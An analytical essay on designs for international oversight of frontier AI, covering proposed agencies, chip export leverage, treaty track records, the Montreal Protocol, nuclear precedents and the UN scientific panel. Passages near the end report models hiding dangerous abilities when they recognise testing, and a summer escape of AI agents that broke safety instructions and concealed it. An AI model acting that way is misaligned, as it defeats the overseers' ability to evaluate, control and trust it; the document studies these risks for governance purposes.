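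Belfield's careful schedule became outdated quickly. It has testing institutes evaluating the GPT-5 generation over 2025 and assumes one big jump to a new generation every year or two. By June 2026 the US government was asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and that version number suggests a series of smaller releases. Inspectors prepared for occasional large evaluations would be short of staff.

However, Belfield thinks that a new institution could take years or decades to build, and the nuclear agency needed thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. Supporters can reply that the delay happens once, and that a well-designed body could then act quickly. Member states might agree on the general rule and let technical staff update the tests and thresholds. Ho and colleagues also suggest working with expert bodies that move faster.

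An existing organisation could adopt the same procedures, though, without negotiating a founding agreement first. Speed is the weakest of the four reasons for creating something new. It is a better reason to start testing and reporting through existing institutes while governments negotiate the rest.

### The main designs

Ho and colleagues outlined four institutions with different roles. In the same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Belfield later compared this organisation with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

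| Design | Members | Powers | Trigger | What happens to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | Experts from many countries | Publishes assessments | None | Nothing |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Governments, perhaps with companies and civil society | Sets standards, helps states apply them, may monitor compliance | Advanced systems that pose global risks; where to draw the line is open | They may lose access to AI or computing power, or face import bans |
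| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Governments and companies | Buys or builds AI and shares it with members | Joining, perhaps on condition of accepting regulation | They do not get its AI |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Leading researchers, with public and private backing | Studies models that developers agree to share | None | They can use its published safety findings |
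| International AI Organisation (Trager and colleagues) | States | Monitors and certifies national regulation | A state's rules or enforcement fall short | Import bans are one possibility |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Probably US allies, without China | Sets standards, monitors companies and data centres, may inspect them | A training run above a set amount of computing power | They cannot buy large quantities of the most advanced chips |

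Funding is the vaguest part of these proposals. Ho and colleagues would have the Collaborative pool money from member states and development programmes, much as Gavi does for vaccines. Neither they nor Belfield gives a budget for the bodies that would set standards and check compliance.

The UN panel now does most of what the Commission would have done. The Collaborative and the Safety Project could make oversight easier to accept, though neither is an oversight body. A poorer country might agree to regulate AI strictly in return for access to a good model. But a model powerful enough to be worth that trade may also be dangerous to share, so Ho and colleagues would consider excluding states likely to misuse it.

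The most important choice is whether to check states or companies. In Trager and colleagues' design, the international organisation checks whether a country's regulator has proper rules and enforces them, and the regulator checks the developer. Aviation has a similar system, in which governments can close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Ho and colleagues, whose group included Trager, suggest that states could likewise refuse to import AI from an uncertified country. This arrangement is easier to accept because no foreign inspector has to enter a laboratory, but it makes everyone depend on the honesty and skill of the regulator in the developer's own country.

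Belfield's agency would examine companies and their computing clusters directly. It would begin with paperwork, such as checking whether a company had published the safety policy it promised, then try remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors to data centres. Belfield places certification and direct oversight on a spectrum, and a body could start by certifying regulators and move towards inspections as trust grew.

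The Secure Chips Agreement is meant to give states a reason to take part. Its parties would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. These chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A registry to track them could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Since a few countries control the supply chain and chips go out of date quickly, a state could not easily avoid a ban by stockpiling them.

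Belfield acknowledges several problems. A ban encourages smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less computing power. Countries without access may resent a division into haves and have-nots, as many do with nuclear weapons. China could see the scheme as hostile, although Belfield notes that American export controls already cut it off and that the scheme would at least offer it a way to regain access. The design also depends on the best models continuing to need enormous computing clusters. If developers can spread training across many small sites, or find much more efficient methods, the agency will have less to monitor and the chip exporters will have less to withhold.

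Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful about including both great powers. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier systems in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If both claims are right, and both governments admit auditors, a new institution could begin with the United States and China instead of American allies.

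*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes moving some of the decision about how fast AI should develop from governments to a citizens' assembly. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both laboratories and national governments. It might have more legitimacy than a group of rich states, but it would still need another body to check whether developers complied.

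### A worked case: a model crosses a threshold

Suppose that the United States and its allies have adopted Belfield's agency and chip agreement, and that an American company is about to train a new model. Governments have agreed on a capability threshold, with extra duties beginning when a model can find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. Where Belfield leaves details open, this example uses the simplest option. Italics mark what no existing international body could do in December 2026.

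**Notice.** The company's planned run will use more computing power than the law allows without notice, so the company tells the US regulator and submits a risk assessment. Computing power has to serve as the first tripwire because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The regulator passes the notice to the agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation has imagined the domestic half of this procedure for a fictional company called Unicorn AI, whose next run would use about four times the threshold in a law that Congress has not actually passed. *No international body has a right to receive such a notice.*

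While the model is training, the agency sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that is busy with an undeclared job will not answer in time, and the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. No existing international body can do this. The method could expose a secret training run, but not a company that declares its run and then hides its own test results.

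Halfway through training, the company's tests show that the model has crossed the capability threshold. The company must report this to the regulator, which tells the agency, and the agency informs the other members. No international body can require such a report today, though a company could volunteer it and its government could choose to share it.

**Testing.** Independent evaluators, probably from a national testing institute, repeat the company's tests using methods that the agency has approved. The institutes can already do this kind of work, including jointly, when a developer agrees. *No international body can insist on it.*

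The US regulator decides whether to authorise a release, demand more tests or safeguards, require further training to make the model safer, or refuse. The agency then judges whether the regulator followed the common standard. The American government showed in June that it could restrict a model, so the domestic step is possible, though improvised. But no international body could currently find that the regulator had broken a common rule, because governments have not agreed on a binding one. The United States would veto any Security Council order.

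If the company refuses to comply and continues the run, the US government can halt it, penalise the company and stop it from accumulating more advanced chips. This requires a strong American law but no international body.

**Refusal by the government.** Now suppose that the regulator approves the release against the evaluators' advice. The agency declares that the United States is not complying, and the other parties to the chip agreement must stop large shipments until it does. *No international body could make that finding or set off that penalty.*

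Even with the new agency in place, the last step would probably fail. The penalty would require Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cut off the United States, their most powerful ally. Belfield names that alliance as one of the reasons they support chip controls. The penalty would also come too late, because the company already owns the chips it used to train the model. A shortage of new chips would mainly delay its next model.

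The result is different if the company is in the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which Belfield describes as large importers of advanced chips without an effective system of frontier regulation. The exporters could tolerate the consequences of cutting off either country, and the threat alone might persuade its government to regulate. Belfield's design is therefore much better at stopping new havens for unregulated AI than at controlling the countries where developers work today. In the case of the United States, the agency would mainly inform US allies that a dangerous model existed and that the evaluators had advised against releasing it.

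### What Guterres has asked for

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

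The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he wanted AI companies to be accountable for their products, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology are.

As reported, neither speech named the body that would carry out the oversight. "Independent" might mean independent of companies, which a committee of governments could be, or independent of governments too, which would require a quite different kind of body. Guterres also left open whether the framework would be binding, which models it would cover, what inspectors could see and who would pay. In the worked case, his request would cover testing and some of the reporting, but it doesn't specify who decides or what happens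 after a refusal.

Guterres's call is not clearly a request for a new institution either. He told the Council that governments must use the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel to build cooperation. The deadline is also a little uncertain, because allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's news report, describes a call to begin discussions, and governments could satisfy that without finishing anything.

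The summit's written outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Many participants may care as much about getting computing power as about inspecting those who have it, and they proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. A framework that offered both computing power and inspections would probably attract more members than an inspectorate alone.

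### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and on 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. ABC News reports the results of the Council's tenth straw poll, in which a "discourage" vote from any of the five permanent members could signal a veto. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with 11 votes in favour and four against, including two permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, including one permanent member. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana had the same totals, but with two permanent members against. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, had seven in favour and eight against, including three permanent members.

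Nobody can therefore say yet what the next Secretary-General thinks of an AI agency. At least one candidate favours strong rules, according to an AFP report that Digital Journal published in September, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Grossi knows better than any rival how an inspectorate works, but that experience does not settle whether AI should have one. Michelle Bachelet of Chile joined other candidates at a UN town hall in July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2021, when she was UN human rights chief, her office recommended that states ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and suspend the sale and use of high-risk ones. Those proposals concern how people use AI more than how companies build it.

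The UN Charter does not specify what should happen if the Council does not choose a secretary-general in time (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats expect that a current under-secretary-general would then act as caretaker. A caretaker could keep the panel and the Dialogue running, but would have little authority to press governments for a framework they have not begun to negotiate.

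## How well international agreements and organisations have worked

Supporters of a new AI agency cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, while opponents cite internet governance or the Global Partnership on AI. Almost any position can be supported by a well-chosen example, so it helps to start with studies that include failures as well as successes.

### What treaties achieve on average

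Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, were the first to combine the quantitative research on whether treaties work. They searched about 24,000 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and found 224. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 of the 250,000 or more treaties that exist.

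The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and migration. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Zero means no detectable effect, and chance alone rarely produces a value above about 2 or below about −2. The Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect can be distinguished from chance more than how large it is, because a big enough study can give a trivial effect a high score.

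Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security) the researchers found no significant effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record and was associated with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a briefing on the study, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

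The researchers compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. They defined enforcement as the power of a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Poirier told the science magazine Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

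This is discouraging for AI, because governments have so far agreed mostly to transparency without penalties. There are still two reasons not to give up on oversight. First, oversight in many treaties means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is much weaker than an inspector in a data centre. Second, governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case enforcement would look more effective than it is.

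Trade treaties probably do well because each government gains from keeping them and its partners can withdraw those gains if it doesn't. A government that promises not to train a dangerous model gives something up immediately for a benefit that everyone shares, so the promise looks more like an environmental or security treaty. Belfield's plan to make access to advanced chips depend on compliance would make it more like a trade treaty.

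Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD or the WTO had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects also seemed to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew, perhaps because the need for consensus weakens the text. But economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so the treaties' subject matter may explain part of the difference.

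Treaties also appeared to have larger effects when researchers evaluated them at signing than after they came into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves may change behaviour. Another possible explanation is that states sign up to what they were about to do anyway. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, traces this suspicion through earlier research on international organisations.

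### What happens to organisations after governments found them

Using data from 1948 to 2013, Gray classified 70 organisations that promote free trade as living, dead or "zombies". A living organisation held at least one meeting a year, and its members traded with one another at least as much as a *gravity model* predicted. This kind of model estimates how much two countries would trade without an agreement, based on the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. A zombie stayed active, but its members traded less than predicted. A dead organisation was inactive or missing from the standard yearbook of international organisations. About 52% were living, 38% zombies and 10% dead.

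Even this test is generous, because the members of a living organisation might have traded just as much without it, and most belong to several trade agreements at once.

Living organisations tended to have secretariats with real freedom to act, and headquarters in places where people wanted to work. Gray had no direct measure of staff quality, so used as a proxy the extra pay that the US State Department gives employees in difficult cities. CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organisation, put its secretariat in Georgetown when Guyana was relatively prosperous. By 2007 the extra pay for working there was 25%, and a later report commissioned by CARICOM described trouble filling senior posts. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with AI companies, which can pay far more than any secretariat.

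Gray also counted the competing organisations in each region and found no clear link between their number and an organisation's health. This weakens the warning that another AI body would take resources from existing ones, but the concern remains because people who can evaluate a frontier model are much harder to find than trade officials.

An organisation can also fail at its original job and succeed at another. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, never did much to liberalise trade. It turned to security in 1990, when it intervened in Liberia's civil war, and many came to regard its peacekeeping system as the best in Africa. This supports the case for extending existing bodies, although it took a war in a member state to bring about the change.

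Trade bodies may be unusual, but other kinds of international organisation also close often. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) quotes Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that "overall mortality is high". Of 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015, after an average of 23 years. Closures rose around the world wars and after the Cold War. Organisations with worldwide membership survived best, as did those with technical jobs, such as the International Telecommunication Union, which dates from 1865. Security organisations were the most likely to disappear without a successor.

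Nearly half of the 218 international organisations that ceased to exist merged with another body or passed their work to a replacement, much as the Global Partnership on AI merged with the OECD's programme.

Small negotiating groups therefore seem to produce stronger treaties, while large organisations last longer. An inspectorate founded by a few frontier states to deal with a security problem would resemble the short-lived organisations. It might still be worth founding, because a body that prevented a disaster and closed after 20 years would have done more good than one that met for a century without effect.

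*Institutional choice and global commerce* (Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, 2013) examines how governments choose between old and new bodies. Governments can use the institution that already handles a subject, select among several, change the rules of one, or create another. They consider these options roughly from least to most risky and often stop at the first that seems good enough. In their conclusion, Jupille and colleagues stress how much existing institutions shape the choice.

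The G7's decision to pass AI work to the OECD fits this theory. The Global Partnership on AI fits it badly, because Canada and France pushed for a new organisation when the OECD was already working on AI. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that governments often replace organisations they could have reformed. The theory describes how governments choose, and the option they find least risky may not be the one that works.

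### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest success comes from a field where treaties have worked poorly on average. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They also destroyed the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to cooperate on research and to negotiate further, but they did not commit to cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. Two years later, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their production and use of five CFCs. It also required them to freeze production and use of three halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

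Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) explains that members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join lost its imports of them. A company also gained little by moving its factory to a non-member, because it could not sell to the main markets from there.

Poorer countries objected that richer ones had already profited from the chemicals. They received more time to comply and, from 1990, a promise of money. By 2023 the Multilateral Fund had paid out more than $4 billion to help them switch to alternatives. China and India joined once governments had agreed on the fund. According to Third Bit, complying made economic sense for them because the fund made the alternatives affordable.

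The Montreal Protocol's timetable for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals was easy to tighten. Expert panels reviewed the science, technology and economics at least every four years. Members could then speed up cuts in a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that included majorities of both richer and poorer countries, and the decision bound every member. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The original requirement to halve CFCs soon became a complete phase-out. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs by about 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, apart from small exempted uses.

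The Montreal Protocol's results are unusually well measured. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the protocol halted 99% of world production of these chemicals. Scientists have since recorded the first fall in atmospheric levels of HCFCs, which industry had adopted as a milder replacement for CFCs. Rooper (2024), in *An International Climate Success Story*, puts the drop at about three-quarters of a percentage point. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the ozone treaties with preventing 443 million cases of skin cancer in the United States by 2100. This figure comes from comparing the real world with a modelled one without the treaties, so it is less certain than the production data.

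There was cheating too. After 2012, monitoring stations detected more CFC-11 in the air than reported production could explain, which revealed the problem without factory inspections. Researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China.

In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases it had encouraged as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (Du Toit, 2023) describes this as a significant step against climate change. An existing body thus took on a related problem, and it helped that many of the same companies, officials and replacement technologies were involved.

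The Montreal Protocol's success with CFCs depended on economics as well as treaty design. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls the protocol a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers because the phase-out opened up new business for them. The protocol made much slower progress on methyl bromide, a pesticide. Growers, especially in the United States, argued that they had no good substitute, and they won exemptions for years after the deadline. This comparison is more informative than most because the same treaty covered both chemicals under different economic conditions.

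### What frontier AI shares with CFCs

| Condition | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese |
| Cheap substitutes | Producers could sell replacements for most uses | None for buyers who want the most capable model |
| Measurable harm | Instruments track the ozone layer | Many kinds of harm, with no common measure |
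| Visible cheating | Banned chemicals show up in the air | Outsiders can see a large data centre, but not what it is computing |
| Leverage over non-members | Members cut off trade in the chemicals | Exporters could withhold chips or models, though the leading producers would be hard to punish |
| Help for poorer states | A dedicated fund | Proposals for shared computing power |

The small number of producers helps, since a few governments could reach nearly all of them, but the lack of a substitute matters more. Refrigerator buyers did not care whether the gas inside was a CFC, whereas buyers of frontier AI want the capability itself, and the same ability to find security flaws that helps defenders is dangerous in an attacker's hands. The nearest substitute would be an equally useful model with reliable safeguards. If such safeguards were inexpensive, the companies that knew how to build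 them might lobby to make them mandatory, as chemical companies came to support limits on CFCs. If they were expensive, companies would probably seek exemptions, as farmers did for methyl bromide.

The harm from AI is also harder to agree on than ozone loss, which had one main cause and which scientists could measure. AI can contribute to a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of human control, and experts disagree about how likely each of these is. Governments can measure computing power, but it is only an input, so to set a limit they have to judge what a given amount will produce.

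Not all of the conditions have to be present, and an AI agreement could copy individual parts of the protocol. Scheduled reviews with binding adjustments look especially useful for a technology that changes within months, though four years between reviews would be far too long.

The Montreal Protocol's approach to ozone depletion has not carried over to climate change, although both problems come mainly from industrial gases that build up in the atmosphere. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that the protocol offers lessons for climate change but is not a role model. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. AI resembles ozone depletion less than climate change does, so there is little reason to expect the whole approach to carry over easily to AI.

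### Why precedents mislead

People who write about AI tend to pick famous organisations that still exist. For *Global Governance* (2024), Microsoft commissioned case studies of bodies in aviation, particle physics, nuclear energy, climate science and finance. All of these still operate, but more than a third of the organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data no longer exist. A reader who saw only Microsoft's list would badly overestimate a new body's chances of survival. Microsoft would also be subject to many of the rules it discusses. Still, it sensibly advises asking which functions AI needs instead of which institution it most resembles.

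The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also draws lessons from nuclear safety, climate, trade and health. It credits the WTO with "efficient, fair, and orderly cross-border trade" but does not estimate how much of that trade the WTO caused. When the paper was published, the WTO's appeals body had not had enough judges to hear a case since December 2019.

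Differences in the difficulty of the job also distort comparisons between organisations. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, describe a distinction between "benign" problems, where states want the same thing, and "malign" ones, where their interests conflict. Some researchers consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community. Similarly, a postal union has an easier job than an arms inspectorate because every country wants its letters to arrive, so a better record would be only weak evidence that the postal union is better designed.

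The bias can also make strong mandates look more effective than they are. Governments may give an organisation a strong mandate only after they have settled most of their differences, so the mandate appears to have caused the cooperation.

It is hard to measure what an agreement achieved because researchers can't observe what would have happened without it. They can sometimes compare members with non-members, but states choose whether to join, and those that join may differ from the start. Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which left researchers without a comparison group. Kalfagianni and Young find that researchers also define success differently. Some ask whether an agreement solved the problem, while others look at its outputs or at changes in behaviour.

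An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems. Many environmental treaties require their members to evaluate whether the treaty is working (Selin and Selin, 2026, *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*). An AI agreement could do the same, and its members could record, before it takes effect, what developers test, disclose and withhold. Otherwise, supporters and critics will have only anecdotes to judge whether it has worked by 2035.

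### What researchers take from nuclear history

Nuclear technology is the most common precedent in proposals about catastrophic AI risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use this analogy. These works cover the technology's early years, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

Many of the lessons come from failures. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, under which countries would hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups in the review, think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead, and they expect rivals to see similar AI proposals the same way. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and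 wanted to stop nuclear weapons spreading further.

Researchers disagree about how well secrecy works. Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success, though they probably made other physicists think harder about the uses of their work. Ord is more sceptical because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Ord argues that a laboratory that cannot keep its lead secret should not count on having time to work out safety at the last moment.

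They also disagree about how much of the nuclear system could work for AI. Critics reply that software is harder to track than uranium, that private companies lead the field, and that no event has united opinion as Hiroshima did. Baker is more hopeful that inspectors could check compliance by concentrating on chips. Sastry and colleagues like the idea of controlling a scarce input, but they note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a trained model's weights has no exact parallel in nuclear history.

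Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear technology and AI is useful even where the two differ, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, shows them what will not work, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but an analogy that is useful whether or not it fits cannot count as evidence for any particular institution. The review also left out work that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations, so it probably contains fewer outright sceptics than the wider debate. Its sources acknowledge the basic limitation that the nuclear age happened only once and cannot be rerun with different decisions.

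Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have sounded naive. That period ended before governments had agreed on international nuclear control, and today's inspections came from narrower agreements that took another two decades. The leaders who signed the September call, and Guterres with his one-year deadline, are in effect betting that AI has created a similar opportunity.

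## Shared scientific assessment

Governments that want joint rules for frontier AI need scientific assessments like those that expert panels gave the members of the Montreal Protocol, since they can hardly agree on a capability threshold while they disagree about what the models can do. Two assessments are now meant to meet this need. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first report in July 2026, and a separate assessment that began outside the UN is in its second edition.

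### How the climate panel works

The usual model for an international scientific assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two existing organisations, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created it in 1988, so the IPCC also began as a hybrid, a new body set up by existing ones.

A plenary of all member governments sets the IPCC's rules of procedure and helps decide which questions the next report should answer. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau elected by the governments picks the authors. The authors assess published research rather than doing their own, then send drafts to outside reviewers and governments for comment.

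Government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that ministers are most likely to read, line by line, so negotiators can treat it as common ground. The scientists remain responsible for the full report. The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later.

Suppose government delegates had to approve the UN AI panel's reports line by line. The panel's July report contains the statement that "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". The United States, home to most of those developers, might well have objected, and delegates could have debated the word "largely" for hours. But if they had approved the sentence, the US government would have found it awkward to dispute a year later.

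Scientific assessment on the IPCC model is slow. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI assessment begun in December 2020 on that timetable would be due about now and would answer questions governments chose two years before ChatGPT was released.

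An IPCC report takes years, but most of that time goes to drafting and review. The meeting where governments approve it usually lasts a week or two, so an AI panel could add government approval without becoming as slow as the IPCC. Approval carries bigger risks than delay, because governments could deadlock just before publication or the summary could leave out whatever a powerful state dislikes.

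### How governments set up the UN panel

The General Assembly passed the resolution creating the panel on 26 August 2025. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took part in the negotiations on behalf of 134 developing countries. These countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose channel for giving the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and the panel ended up with much less government involvement than the IPCC.

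Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. They also wanted some distance from the UN, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Oweke recounts that states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies. That office coordinates the secretariat, but the staff include people from two other UN agencies, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

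In February 2026, the General Assembly voted to appoint the 40 members the Secretary-General had proposed. Guterres said the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity (Euronews, 2026). The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members are unpaid, according to Citizen Portal's account of a UN briefing, and Oweke notes that four have their main jobs at big American technology companies.

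The resolution did not specify how the panel should work. At the IPCC, the plenary sets the rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making. At the UN panel, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and administer those rules themselves. Oweke attributes this to political expediency, because governments could not agree on anything more detailed. The arrangement gives the scientists a lot of freedom, but if they make an unpopular decision, they cannot point to a procedure that governments approved.

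### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, met in Madrid in April and published its report on 1 July. Governments attended an informal General Assembly briefing on the panel in June, but they had no right to approve or amend the report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's central warning, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make major decisions but may have missed the chance to act by the time it is clear.

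AI is hard to assess partly because the tests are becoming less informative. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of them, so those tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. A model may have memorised the answers during training. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which could let it hide a dangerous ability. Government experts also mostly receive only the test results that developers choose to share.

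The panel considers AI agents a particular problem for governments. It cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Many existing rules assume a person will check an AI system's output, but the panel found that adding a human reviewer at the end, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It recommends involving people where uncertainty is high or a decision needs ethical judgement. No one has yet turned "human oversight" into a requirement with which an inspector could measure compliance.

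Other findings concern who influences how AI is developed and governed. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. For example, the panel notes that safeguards designed around English and Western banking might miss a scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money.

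The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported conflicting evidence on jobs. One study found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel took the difference as a sign that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. This is plausible, but the two studies also measured different groups.

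The 40 members affirmed "broad" agreement with the report and did not have to endorse every point. This allowed them to finish in four months, but it also means that governments cannot tell which statements all 40 accept and which a minority would have removed.

### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The report came out five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, so delegations had little time to study it or get instructions from their capitals. The full text was available at launch in English and French, but only the executive summary was available in the UN's other four official languages.

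The main idea from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives without creating an international regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that small coalitions could work on shared problems, such as pooling computing power or detecting deepfakes, and other countries could adopt the results. A UN partnerships hub would help them find each other and share what they learn.

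Costa Rica made the most concrete proposal, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would keep their own AI laws but use the same terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and compatible incident reports. They would also develop tests in several languages. A company could then show that it complied in several countries without repeating the same certification. Chatham House likes the plan because its measures are technical and states could agree on them even while relations are bad. But it acknowledges that the plan cannot impose limits on the United States or China, so the plan would help other countries coordinate without giving them any control over a frontier developer.

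The harder task, agreeing on shared priorities, is left to the second Dialogue in May 2027. The panel has to present its findings at every Dialogue, as the Center on International Cooperation notes, and its next annual report is due in time for the May meeting.

Those talks could provide some of what line-by-line approval provides for climate science. The scientists would publish what they think, and governments would then negotiate a separate text on which problems they accept as common priorities. This protects the report from political editing, but it will only work if negotiators have the report well before May, because consultations have to start months earlier. If it again appears only five days ahead, it will be too late to shape them.

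### Shorter briefs between reports

The resolution also lets the panel publish thematic briefs. While governments were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups report every six months and release extra reports on urgent topics as preliminary drafts. The thematic briefs are fairly close to those extra reports. Oweke cautions that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

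The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* as an unedited advance version on 21 September 2026. The paper dealt with the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer, drawing on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. It gave no probability for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations, though it reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and other fields.

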